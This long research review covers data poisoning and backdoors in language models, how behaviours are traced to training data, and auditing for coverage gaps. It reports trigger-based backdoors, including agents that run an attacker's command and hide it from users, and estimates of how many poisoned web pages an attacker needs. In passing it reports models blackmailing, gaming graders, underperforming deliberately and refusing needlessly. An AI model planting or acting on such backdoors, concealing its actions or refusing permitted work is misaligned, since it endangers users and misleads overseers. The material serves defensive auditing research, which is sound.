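The methods can find a harmful source, at least when it makes up half the data and looks nothing like the rest. The judge missed 163 risky examples, 2.7% of the remaining data, but the model still gave no misaligned answers. Influence functions found more of the risky examples than activation changes did but left twice as much misalignment, so misalignment depends on more than the number of examples removed.

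Paulo and colleagues removed parts of the bad career advice that had made about 45% of Olmo 3's answers misaligned. Removing a random 20% hardly changed this rate. Removing the 20% with the most influence reduced it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least influence raised it to almost 55%. These are averages over 12 training runs, so the differences are unlikely to be noise.

But they couldn't explain what makes an example influential. Confident and clearly wrong advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. The influence rankings also differed between models, and on some datasets two models' rankings were negatively correlated. An auditor therefore can't safely compute influence scores on one model and use them to clean another's data.

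### How far does the negative result go?

One reader called the title of Rosser and Lee's post mildly misleading, and the team agreed that the work isn't relevant to filtering pretraining data. Another reader questioned an experiment in which Rosser and Lee deleted the asterisks that mark bold text from training examples, and the model still used bold text as often as before. The reader's quick replication, done with Claude, suggested that deleting the asterisks does reduce bold text if one edits the right examples and not only the coding data. Before fine-tuning, the model in the replication used bold text in 69% of answers, compared with 29% in the original experiment. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors.

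The training run was also a crude approximation of the real one. Only 49% of the resulting model's answers were usable as assistant responses, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 Think.

The 1% sample is a more serious limitation for thinly covered domains. It would contain only about three of Olmo 3's 290 identity prompts, so the experiment had little chance of detecting the effect of a small set. Rosser and Lee mostly studied general habits that could show up in answers on any subject. Their result is strong evidence that such habits are hard to remove by filtering fine-tuning data, but it is little help in judging whether what a model says about its maker can be traced to particular training examples.

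### Replacing answers works better than deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* (2026) describes a similar problem with Gemini. The team fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 of Olmo 3's prompts, using either the answers from Olmo 3's training data or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro. After training on Gemini's answers, the model often produced text doubting that the year was 2026, and it used blackmail in a contrived test. These behaviors were largely absent when the team used the answers from Olmo 3's data instead.

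The team then focused on 734 prompts for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using Olmo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubts about the year, but dropping the 734 prompts had almost no effect. Similarly, using Olmo's answers for 540 prompts that involved role-play removed the blackmail, but dropping those prompts had almost no effect.

Luo and colleagues' experiments on declining to answer had a similar result. Redundancy is probably the reason here too, since all the remaining prompts still had Gemini's answers.

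Attribution methods that predict the effect of removing data can miss the responsible examples. If several parts of the data are each large enough to produce a behavior, removing one of them changes nothing, because the others still produce it. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the removed part was harmless.

Google DeepMind also made a model blackmail more often by changing less than 1% of its training dataset. The team replaced Olmo's answers with Gemini's on 89 safety-related prompts. But almost every substitution it tried changed how often the model blackmailed, so there may be nothing special about those 89.

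### Taught or elicited?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their failure. Every example might contribute a little to a behavior such as the liberal lean, so that no small group is responsible. Or the mid-trained model might already be capable of the behavior as part of an assistant character, and fine-tuning might mainly get it to adopt that character consistently. They favor the second, partly because Olmo 3's mid-training already included Tülu 3's demonstrations.

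To test it, they started the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay," which nudges it toward acting like an assistant. Its behavior moved toward that of the fine-tuned model, sometimes all the way. Here is how this compares with the other results:

| Behavior | Did targeted removal clearly beat random removal? | Did coding data alone bring it out? | Did starting with "Okay" close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
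| Refusal | Yes | No | No |
| Validating feelings | No | Partly | Partly |
| Bold text | No | Partly | Partly |
| The other four | No | Yes | Mostly |

A behavior is taught if removing particular examples weakens it and adding them to unrelated data produces it. It is elicited if the model is already capable of it and almost any assistant data brings it out. In the earlier tally of pushes, an elicited behavior starts at nearly even odds, so a small push from any data is enough.

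Refusal in Olmo 3 meets both conditions for a taught behavior, and Tülu 3's invention denials meet the first. Tülu 3 was presumably also taught to credit Ai2 with creating Claude, since coding problems are unlikely to have brought that out. Behaviors that come from a small set of examples in a thinly covered domain are probably mostly taught, and they should be easier to trace because few other examples can replace the ones removed.

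*Watch the Weights* (2025) provides tentative support. It looks for distinctive directions in the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. Political content made up about 2–4% of the OLMo training data it sampled, but none of the directions it found had to do with politics. Content about Midjourney, an image generator, made up about 0.1%, yet three directions were specific to it. The 0.1% estimate is very rough because it rests on three or four examples in each sample of 3,000.

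Validating feelings doesn't fit either category neatly. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off fine-tuned answers just before the behavior appeared and had both models continue them. The results suggested that fine-tuning had taught the behavior, even though removing examples didn't weaken it. Targeted removal worked somewhat better when they started from a copy of Olmo 3 that hadn't been through mid-training. So mid-training may supply some of the behavior, and an auditor who searches only the fine-tuning data would miss that part.

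A taught behavior can also be hard to filter out if it runs through whole answers. Bhalla and colleagues planted several traits by changing the answers to 5% of the prompts in Olmo 3's post-training data and training Llama 3.1 on the result. In one case, the changed answers mentioned goblins, and the model then brought up goblins in about half its responses, even in unrelated contexts. Removing the words that expressed a trait reduced it, but less reliably for broad traits such as formality than for narrow ones.

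### Inspecting a model without its data

If a model's weights are public, outsiders can search them for traces of training data they can't see. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary web text through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. When they magnified this difference and added it to a fine-tuned model's activations, the model's answers resembled its training data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking responded to a request for a joke with a method for baking a cake.

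An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many messages.

But these models had trained on little besides the subject in question. Adding one unrelated document for every ten relevant ones made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the general topic. Ordinary chat training left almost no traces. Only about one in 3,800 of Tülu 3's demonstrations is an invention denial, so this method would probably miss them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that regenerating the training data for the same behavior can make it consistently harder to detect inside a model, so a method's success on one set of test models may not carry over to others.

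*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models, each trained to have a hidden behavior, such as loyalty to a country, and to deny it. An AI investigator discovered the behavior 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model and 58% of the time with the best tool, which has the model continue many different pieces of text. Tools that read activations did worse. Behaviors were harder to find if the model had learned them from demonstrations instead of documents describing them, so the effects of a small demonstration set may be hard to find too.

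In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report what they had learned. They gave about 600 copies of Llama 3.3 known behaviors, then trained a single add-on to get each copy to describe its own. With this add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool they compared. The add-on produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models.

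The add-on also produces many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues tried a version of it on two models trained to underperform deliberately, and 33% of the responses reported behavior of that kind, compared with 16% of the responses from models without that training. When they applied the add-on to the original Llama, many of the behaviors it reported came from the add-on's own training examples.

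## How few poisoned examples are enough, and does clean data dilute them?

Tülu 3's developers accidentally taught it that Benjamin Franklin never invented the lightning rod. An attacker could do something similar on purpose by planting poisoned examples, which teach a model something its developer doesn't want. Most research on this concerns backdoors, which are hard to notice because the model behaves normally unless a prompt contains the trigger.

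Researchers used to describe these attacks by the share of the training data the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. For Olmo 3's pretraining, 0.1% would be 5.9 billion tokens, which is more than most attackers could hope to plant. If an attack's success depended on this share, models would become safer as their training data grew.

### The number matters more than the share

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

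The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but didn't work at all with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a share over 20 times smaller had about the same effect.

The team found the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model and varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far.

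Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on up to 100,000 examples to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. From a curve fitted to the results, they estimate that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, though they warn that other curves would fit too. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German, whether the set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

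The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the model is trained. In the sets of 1,000, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number GPT-3.5 Turbo needed from 20 to 90. The behaviors were also very simple, and Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors.

### A trigger creates its own domain

Coverage could explain this. If an attacker picks a trigger found in no clean example, the poisoned examples make up 100% of the examples containing it, and adding clean data lowers only their share of the whole dataset. *Nightshade* (2023), a study of image generators, made the related argument that an attacker has to outweigh only the clean images of the targeted concept and related ones, not the whole dataset. Even a common concept such as "dog" appeared in only about 0.1% of the training images.

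The GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment is a good test of this explanation. Its clean examples were questions with English answers, much like the poisoned examples but without the trigger. As the team added more clean examples, the share of all questions that had to be poisoned for the attack to succeed fell from 5–9% to 0.05–0.09%. The poisoned share of questions with the trigger stayed constant.

In the Llama experiment, Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned answers to them, and the data they added was all harmless instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if refusals greatly outnumbered the poisoned answers.

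The coverage explanation also predicts that the poisoned examples' share of the training data will matter when the poison contradicts clean data on the same subject. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested this by continuing to pretrain models on false versions of facts they had already learned, such as the claim that ice hockey is played with a ball. The models preferred the false answer 5–9% of the time at a poison ratio of 0.1, and 27–33% of the time at 0.5. The increase fits the prediction, although the higher ratio may also have meant more false examples.

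But a local share of 100% isn't enough by itself, since the 100 documents that failed had it too. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model 161 times to add a hidden, harmful tool call when a certain cue was present. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples learned the backdoor reliably, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. In the earlier tally, a hidden tool call probably starts with worse odds than a switch to German, so it takes more examples to overcome the prior.

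Clean examples related to the planted behavior can also weaken a backdoor, even if they don't contain its trigger. Souly and colleagues took copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor that made them switch to German and trained them to answer German questions in English. One hundred of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

### Clean data can make the poison work

In these experiments, clean data either weakened the backdoor or made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can also make a backdoor possible.

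Researchers told a copy of the open model Qwen3-8B to respond only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained no German. A second copy trained on them never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or no one.

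This would be odd enough if it happened only with hidden signals in number lists, but the effect also occurs with more obvious data. Fine-tuning on outdated bird names can make a model answer as if it lived in the 19th century. After training on 600 such examples, all with requests from Michael, Qwen3-8B did this in about 8% of its answers to Michael. When the team added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the rate rose to 72%. (An AI judge scored the answers, and the team found it lenient.)

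A third experiment used small training sets of 970 examples. In the poisoned examples, a system prompt asked the model only to pass the grader, and the model gamed the grading of its work. Developers sometimes use prompts like this to keep a bad habit from spreading to other situations. Before this training, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 4.3% of the time. The rate rose to 6.7% when all the examples were poisoned and to 15.7% when only 20% (194) were. These two higher figures are the peak rates during each training run, so they may overstate the effect.

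More training doesn't explain the results. In the German experiment, training on the poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took had no effect, and with 20 times as many poisoned lists, the model answered in German at most 4% of the time. The clean data also had to resemble the poisoned lists. When the team replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German.

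### Separating the trigger from the task

Every poisoned example combines the task of continuing a list with the name Michael. A model trained only on these examples could associate German with either the task or the name. The clean lists have the same task without the German, so only the name remains as a reliable cue for German.

Clarke and colleagues express this as a regression with two weights. The weight u is how much of the trait the model associates with the task, and v is how much it associates with the trigger. For n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, training amounts to choosing u and v to minimize

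n_p(1 − u − v)² + (a + q n_c)u² + c v².

The first term is zero when the two weights together account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The second penalizes linking the trait to the task and grows with the number of clean examples. The constant q measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The last term penalizes linking the trait to the trigger. The constant c is much larger than a because a name is a small part of a prompt, so making the model's behavior depend on it takes a larger change.

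Ordinary chat prompts can contain the trigger but not the task, so only v affects the model's answers to them. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

v = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)].

Take the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, c/n_p is 0.3 and c/a is 30, so v = 1/31.3, or about 0.03. With 10,000 clean examples of the same task, the 30 shrinks to 1,500/10,050, or 0.15, and v rises to 1/1.45, or 0.69. Here are more cases, all with q = 1:

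| Clean examples | v with 5,000 poisoned examples | v with 100 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.06 |

If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), v stays at the value in the first row no matter how much clean data there is. As the second column shows, clean data can't make a very small poisoned set effective, because c/n_p is large when there are few poisoned examples and clean examples don't change it. In the German experiment, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists even with 100,000 clean ones.

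The regression captures the general pattern of the results but misses some details. It predicts that poison alone never works, but another model, Gemma 3, learned to answer in German from 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones. It also leaves out the optimizer, which had a large effect. When the poison is so rare that batches average less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakens the backdoor again.

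The same reasoning may explain another of Pallakonda and colleagues' results. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 runs that learned the hidden tool call made it almost only on prompts with the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones. With too few clean examples for contrast, the model seems to associate the behavior with the task. That would explain why the behavior also appeared without the trigger in Pallakonda and colleagues' tests, which used the same kind of task as training, but didn't appear at all in Clarke and colleagues' tests, which used unrelated questions.

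### Auditing datasets one at a time

Training a copy of the model on only a suspicious set can mislead an auditor. In the extreme case of the 5,000 number lists, the copy would show no change, even if the auditor thought to mention Michael. The lists would become dangerous only after the developer merged them with ordinary data of the same kind.

Testing the whole mix avoids this problem, but then the auditor has to find the trigger. A compromise would be to test each dataset together with clean examples of the same task. These are easy to generate, since the clean lists came from the original model. Clarke and colleagues haven't tried this as an audit.

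Homeopathic learning also complicates data attribution. Removing the 100,000 clean lists would stop the German answers, just as removing the poisoned ones would. An auditor who tested only removal could conclude that the clean lists were responsible. Adding each set separately to unrelated data wouldn't identify the cause either, because neither set has any effect without the other.

Something similar could happen by accident. Developers often train a model on answers from several specialized models. If one of those models has a bad trait, the subject it specializes in could act as the trigger, and the other models' answers would provide the contrast. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify the source of each example, such as special templates, before mixing the data, but they haven't tested this. They also studied only two small language models and a simple image classifier,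 so nobody knows how common the effect is in large models.

### Does poison survive clean post-training?

A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive later training to affect the finished model. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that most backdoors survived post-training when 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned. The exception was jailbreaking, in which the trigger is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests. This fits the coverage explanation, because safety training contains many examples of how to respond to harmful requests.

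Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behavior, in which a trigger leads the model to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned to associate the trigger with the command. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. This training included fine-tuning on about 68,000 examples of terminal use and programming, as well as preference training and reinforcement learning.

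After all this, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 sampled responses for 92.7% of the 995 requests containing the trigger. The command appeared in 50.9% of individual responses. The team uses the first figure as the success rate, arguing that a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The second is a better guide to what happens on a single occasion. The team didn't run the commands, but nearly all would have worked, according to an AI judge.

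The success rate depended heavily on the trigger. The 92.7% is for a trigger that can occur naturally, a file path containing a particular company's name. When the trigger was a string of rare characters, 10.5% of requests produced the command at least once in 32 tries, and 1.8% of all responses contained it. If every request had the same 1.8% chance of producing the command in each response, about 44% would have produced it at least once in 32 tries. The backdoor must therefore have worked fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest.

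At 0.1%, the poison was also a large set, about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the command appeared in at least one of 32 responses for only 1.4% of requests. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than in the 250 longer documents that reliably taught Souly and colleagues' models to produce gibberish. So the finding that 250 documents are enough doesn't carry over to an agent that runs harmful commands, or at least not to one this small.

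Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective with the file-path trigger. In the largest model, the success rate rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after fine-tuning, probably because the model first had to learn how to act as an agent. The clean terminal examples taught the task but presumably didn't show what to do when the trigger appeared. Preference training and reinforcement learning hardly changed the rate.

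Documents that stated the harmful association as fact were also much more effective than example conversations, which reached only 3.2% in the largest model. Later training may therefore override poisoned conversations in the pretraining data more easily. These conversations are also easier to filter out because they look like chat transcripts.

Other kinds of poison fade more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) used poison to make models favor one brand over another without a trigger. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, a pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter model favored the chosen brand 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was under 3 points.

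Model size also had opposite effects in the two studies. Hu and colleagues' success rate rose from 13.1% in their smallest model to 92.7% in their largest. Graf and colleagues' larger models lost more of the planted preference during fine-tuning, possibly because questions about brands resemble ordinary chat, so a larger model may generalize better from clean chat data to those questions. The models in both studies are tiny by current standards, so neither trend is much evidence about frontier models.

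### Poisoned preference pairs

An attacker can also poison preference pairs by marking the harmful answer as the better one whenever the trigger appears. This may require more poisoned data. According to Clarke and colleagues, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr found that poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data wasn't enough to create a backdoor that works on any harmful request. Five percent of Olmo 3 Think's 200,000 preference pairs would be 10,000.

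The 5% threshold could really be a minimum number of pairs. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of post-training poison, including Rando and Tramèr's, didn't vary the amounts of clean and poisoned data to see which mattered. A required percentage would seem to contradict the coverage explanation, since pairs with the trigger should have a local share of 100% however many other pairs there are. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the data for a reward model, which then scored the main model's answers during reinforcement learning, so the backdoor had to pass through two rounds of training. Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model, so their threshold may not apply to it.

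Clean preference pairs can undo earlier poisoning. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the demonstrations created a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time, but clean preference training deactivated it. In Hu and colleagues' agents, preference training lowered the backdoor's success rate only from 92.0% to 91.3%. Their preference pairs were about safety in conversation, which has little to do with the terminal commands the backdoor produced.

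### A doubtful result in a specialist domain

Specialist models seem especially vulnerable to poisoning, because developers often fine-tune them on small datasets. In *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025) trained two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to sort computer security alerts into malicious and benign. They added about 100 malicious alerts from a user called Alice, all labeled benign, to 1,000 correctly labeled alerts. Both models then classified every malicious alert from Alice in the test set as benign. When trained on clean data, Llama 3.1 made this mistake 20% of the time and Qwen3 made it 71% of the time.

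The poisoned models may have learned to call every alert benign, though, rather than learning a backdoor specific to Alice. Before training, Qwen3 never called one of Alice's alerts benign, and its accuracy on the general validation set was 17.3%, as we would expect if it called every alert malicious and 17.3% of them were. A model that called every alert benign would then score 82.7%, exactly what both poisoned models scored. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how often the poisoned models caught malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether this is what happened.

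### Which defenses work?

The simplest defense is to keep training on clean data. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, a long stretch of clean examples afterward brought the backdoor's success rate down to nearly zero. However, *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on clean data removed backdoors when the poisoning rate was high but failed completely when it was low.

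Targeted training takes far fewer examples, as the 100 German questions showed, but the researchers knew which behavior they were trying to remove, and a developer usually doesn't. General training against misconduct might happen to cover the behavior, but Hu and colleagues' safety data didn't.

Pallakonda and colleagues compared four ways to detect their hidden tool call:

| Method | What the defender needs | Did it work? |
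|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The tool calls | Yes |
| Sample answers with a lot of randomness and look for the hidden call | The model's weights | Yes |
| Compare the weights with those of a clean model | The original model and the training recipe | Yes |
| Run alignment benchmarks | The benchmarks and the training recipe | No |

Checking the calls is the most practical method, since it doesn't require knowing the trigger or having access to the model. A small classifier screened every call and passed the most suspicious ones to a language model, which judged whether the user's request justified them. This caught every harmful call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. But the harmful calls all contained the same command, so the test doesn't show how well this method would catch others. Checking calls also can't detect a backdoor that affects only what a model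 writes, such as a false answer about a drug.

The user can't rely on the model's own account of what it did. The poisoned models didn't mention the hidden call in their replies, although nobody had rewarded them for hiding it. They had learned to imitate the original replies in the training data, which didn't mention the call either.

### What access would an attacker need?

To poison pretraining data, an attacker only has to get text onto websites that developers collect, but most of it won't reach the model. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters used for Olmo 3's data. Multiplying these gives

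0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about one page in 750. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the training data would therefore have to try about 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, although they didn't test it on real websites, where protection against bots could lower the odds.

This estimate may be too low. The simulated comments averaged under 40 words, while the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments averaged 1,680 tokens and contained long stretches of gibberish. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed this kind of poison but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims. At the same rate of one page in 750, planting the 500,000 documents behind Hu and colleagues' main result would take over 370 million attempts.

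Graf and colleagues point out that languages with little written text may be easier targets, because the same number of comments would make up a larger share of a model's training text in those languages.

Poisoning fine-tuning data takes far fewer examples but better access. An attacker might, for instance, get a job with a contractor that writes demonstrations. Souly and colleagues say researchers know less about how practical this would be. Someone who publishes a fine-tuned model has the most control, since they choose all of its fine-tuning data. Pallakonda and colleagues assumed this kind of attacker, who could easily supply the 750 to 1,000 examples their backdoor needed.

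## How can coverage gaps be found?

Unlike an attacker, who can create a thinly covered domain by making up a trigger, a developer has to find the ones that already exist, ideally before users do. The evidence can come from the training data, the model's behavior or records of what people ask.

### Counting examples by topic

The obvious method is to sort the training prompts by subject and count them. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) used a Llama model to sort Tülu 3's demonstrations into 12 categories. Math made up 36% of the mix, information seeking 25% and coding 15%. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice together made up about 10%, compared with about 30% in SmolTalk, another open mix.

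Twelve categories are too coarse to reveal a small gap. One percent of Tülu 3's mix is about 9,400 examples, so the 220 identity prompts would not stand out in a category such as information seeking. The labeling also failed for as many as about 28,000 examples (3%), over a hundred times the number of identity prompts.

An auditor can get a finer count by clustering similar prompts, much as TURF does, then counting the examples in each cluster and checking which datasets they came from. TURF's clusters for Tülu 3 hold an average of 376 prompt descriptions each, so a set of 220 prompts could stand out. A small cluster that comes entirely from one dataset is worth reading carefully.

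But a subject that the mix leaves out completely has no cluster, so the auditor needs a list of subjects from another source. Counting prompts also ignores the answers. The count for Tülu 3's 250 invention questions would be the same if half of the answers had confirmed the invention.

### Looking for missing features

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, get their list of subjects from a larger dataset and compare the two inside a model. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Goodfire used to break activations down into recognizable features. The method has five steps:

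1. Train the autoencoder on a model's activations. Theirs had 65,536 features and learned from about 711,000 prompts.
2. For each feature, have a language model read the ten pieces of text that activate it most and judge whether it is relevant to the task. For detecting toxic requests, one relevant feature responded to questions about whom to rob, and another to requests for help cheating on tests.
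3. Run the training set and the larger "anchor" dataset through the model, and record which relevant features each one activates.
4. List the features that the anchor activates and the training set doesn't.
5. Have a language model write examples for each missing feature, and keep those that activate it.

Let gᵢ(x) be the strongest activation of feature i anywhere in example x. A dataset covers the feature if gᵢ(x) exceeds a threshold δ for at least one example. The coverage score is then

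coverage = (relevant features the training set covers) / (relevant features the anchor covers).

If the anchor covers 400 relevant features and the training set covers 300 of them, coverage is 75% and there are 100 gaps to fill.

Adding about 200 synthetic examples that targeted missing features raised a toxicity detector's score from 39.0 to 62.6 out of 100. Examples for randomly chosen features gave a score of 50.6, and examples for underrepresented clusters of ordinary embeddings gave 45.6. So it helped both to use features instead of embedding clusters and to target the missing features. Across synthetic datasets, coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with the detector's score and 0.72 to 0.88 with results on the other tasks.

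The method can't find a gap that the anchor shares. It also counts a feature as covered after a single example, which is a very low threshold given that a few hundred examples can determine a model's behavior. Li and colleagues found that weighting features by how often they appear made little difference, but they measured overall performance on each task, not behavior on one rare subject. Human annotators confirmed that about 85% of the features the language model selected were relevant, but they didn't check the features it rejected, so the method could miss gaps in those.

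### Scoring the data against a goal

A developer can also find gaps by starting from what the model is supposed to do. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* (Asgari Taghanaki, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called GoalCover. A language model asks the developer questions about a broad goal, such as answering medical questions, and splits it into subgoals, such as expertise in cardiology. A second model scores each training example against each subgoal from 0 (irrelevant) to 1 (a direct demonstration) and explains each score. If a subgoal's average score is below a threshold, the tool summarizes the explanations for the low-scoring examples and suggests data to add.

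To test it, the team used keywords to remove relevant examples from datasets of legal summaries, code and medical questions, then checked whether the right score fell:

| Examples removed | Share of dataset left | Subgoal affected | Score before | Score after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills about money | 25.4% | Preserving sums of money | 0.577 | 0.400 | 31% |
| Bills about health | 47.0% | Healthcare terms | 0.232 | 0.022 | 91% |
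| Machine-learning code | 96.2% | Machine-learning libraries | 0.090 | 0.076 | 16% |
| Web code | 91.4% | Web frameworks | 0.141 | 0.128 | 9% |
| Questions about the heart | 93.6% | Cardiology | 0.068 | 0.050 | 26% |
| Questions about drugs | 90.3% | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.039 | 19% |

In every case, the targeted subgoal's score fell more than the others. The six drops average 32%, although the paper reports 25.6%. This is a fairly easy test, since a dataset without the word "cardiac" will naturally score lower on cardiology. It also relies only on a judge's scores, because the team didn't train models on the reduced datasets.

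The bigger problem for small sets is that GoalCover averages scores over the whole dataset. When the team removed the bills about money, the score for healthcare terms rose by 21% because the bills about health, though no more numerous, made up a larger share of what was left. In a mix the size of Tülu 3's, 250 perfect examples would add less than 0.0003 to the average, so a domain with 250 examples would score almost the same as one with none. Counting the examples that score above 0.8 would work better.

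In a separate experiment, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues trained models to summarize financial reports. Training on 4,375 examples chosen by GoalCover gave a score of 4.12 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for 9,216 unfiltered examples. Adding synthetic examples meant to fill the gaps raised the overall score to 4.20, but it lowered the score on six of the ten kinds of report they tested separately and raised it on only one. The evidence that GoalCover can pick out relevant data is therefore better than the evidence that it can fill gaps.

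### Searching the model for misplaced behavior

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a private training mix, but they can test the model. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) that searches for prompts on which a model does something in the wrong situation. It starts with a description of the behavior, such as wrongly contradicting the user, and a long list of prompt features, such as "the query is in Russian". The search then repeats these steps:

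1. Pick up to five features, at random in the first round, and have a language model write a prompt that combines them. A round usually has 360 prompts.
2. Give the prompts to the model under test.
3. Have a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. When a model dismissed a question about a Chinese law on veterans as "a fabricated jailbreak attempt", the judge gave it 91.
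4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far.
5. Give each feature a weight equal to the total score of the saved prompts that contain it, and pick features in proportion to these weights in the next round.

Suppose a search has saved two prompts: one that combines financial terms with a request for PHP code and scored 90, and one that combines financial terms with a formal tone and scored 80. Financial terms get a weight of 170 (90 + 80), PHP 90 and formal tone 80, so half of the next picks will be financial terms. A search typically runs for up to 20 rounds, with 15 searches in parallel, for a total of up to 108,000 prompts for each behavior.

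The table gives the percentage of the final 75 prompts on which each model showed the failure:

| Model | Needless refusal | Wrong contradiction | Ignoring the user's distress or other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
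| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

These figures show how easily a determined search can find failures, not how often users run into them. They date from late 2025, and newer models have since replaced the commercial ones. When Murray and colleagues reworded the top prompts 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, the failure rates were only slightly lower, so the failures didn't depend on one particular wording. Running the Claude models with Anthropic's published system prompts reduced the failures much more.

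SURF tests only single exchanges, and someone has to describe the failure in advance. Its list of features comes from Tülu 3's own training prompts. If those prompts never mention a certain kind of tool, the search is unlikely to combine that tool with other features, so it may miss the domains that open training data leaves out. A list of features from real conversations would help.

### Is it a gap or a misleading correlation?

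A failure that SURF finds may not come from thin coverage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have refused to write the "purchaseVoucher" function because its training data lacked ordinary coding examples with financial terms, which left the model to extrapolate, or because many fraud examples paired the same terms with refusals. Filling a gap requires new examples, but correcting a misleading correlation may require changing thousands of existing ones.

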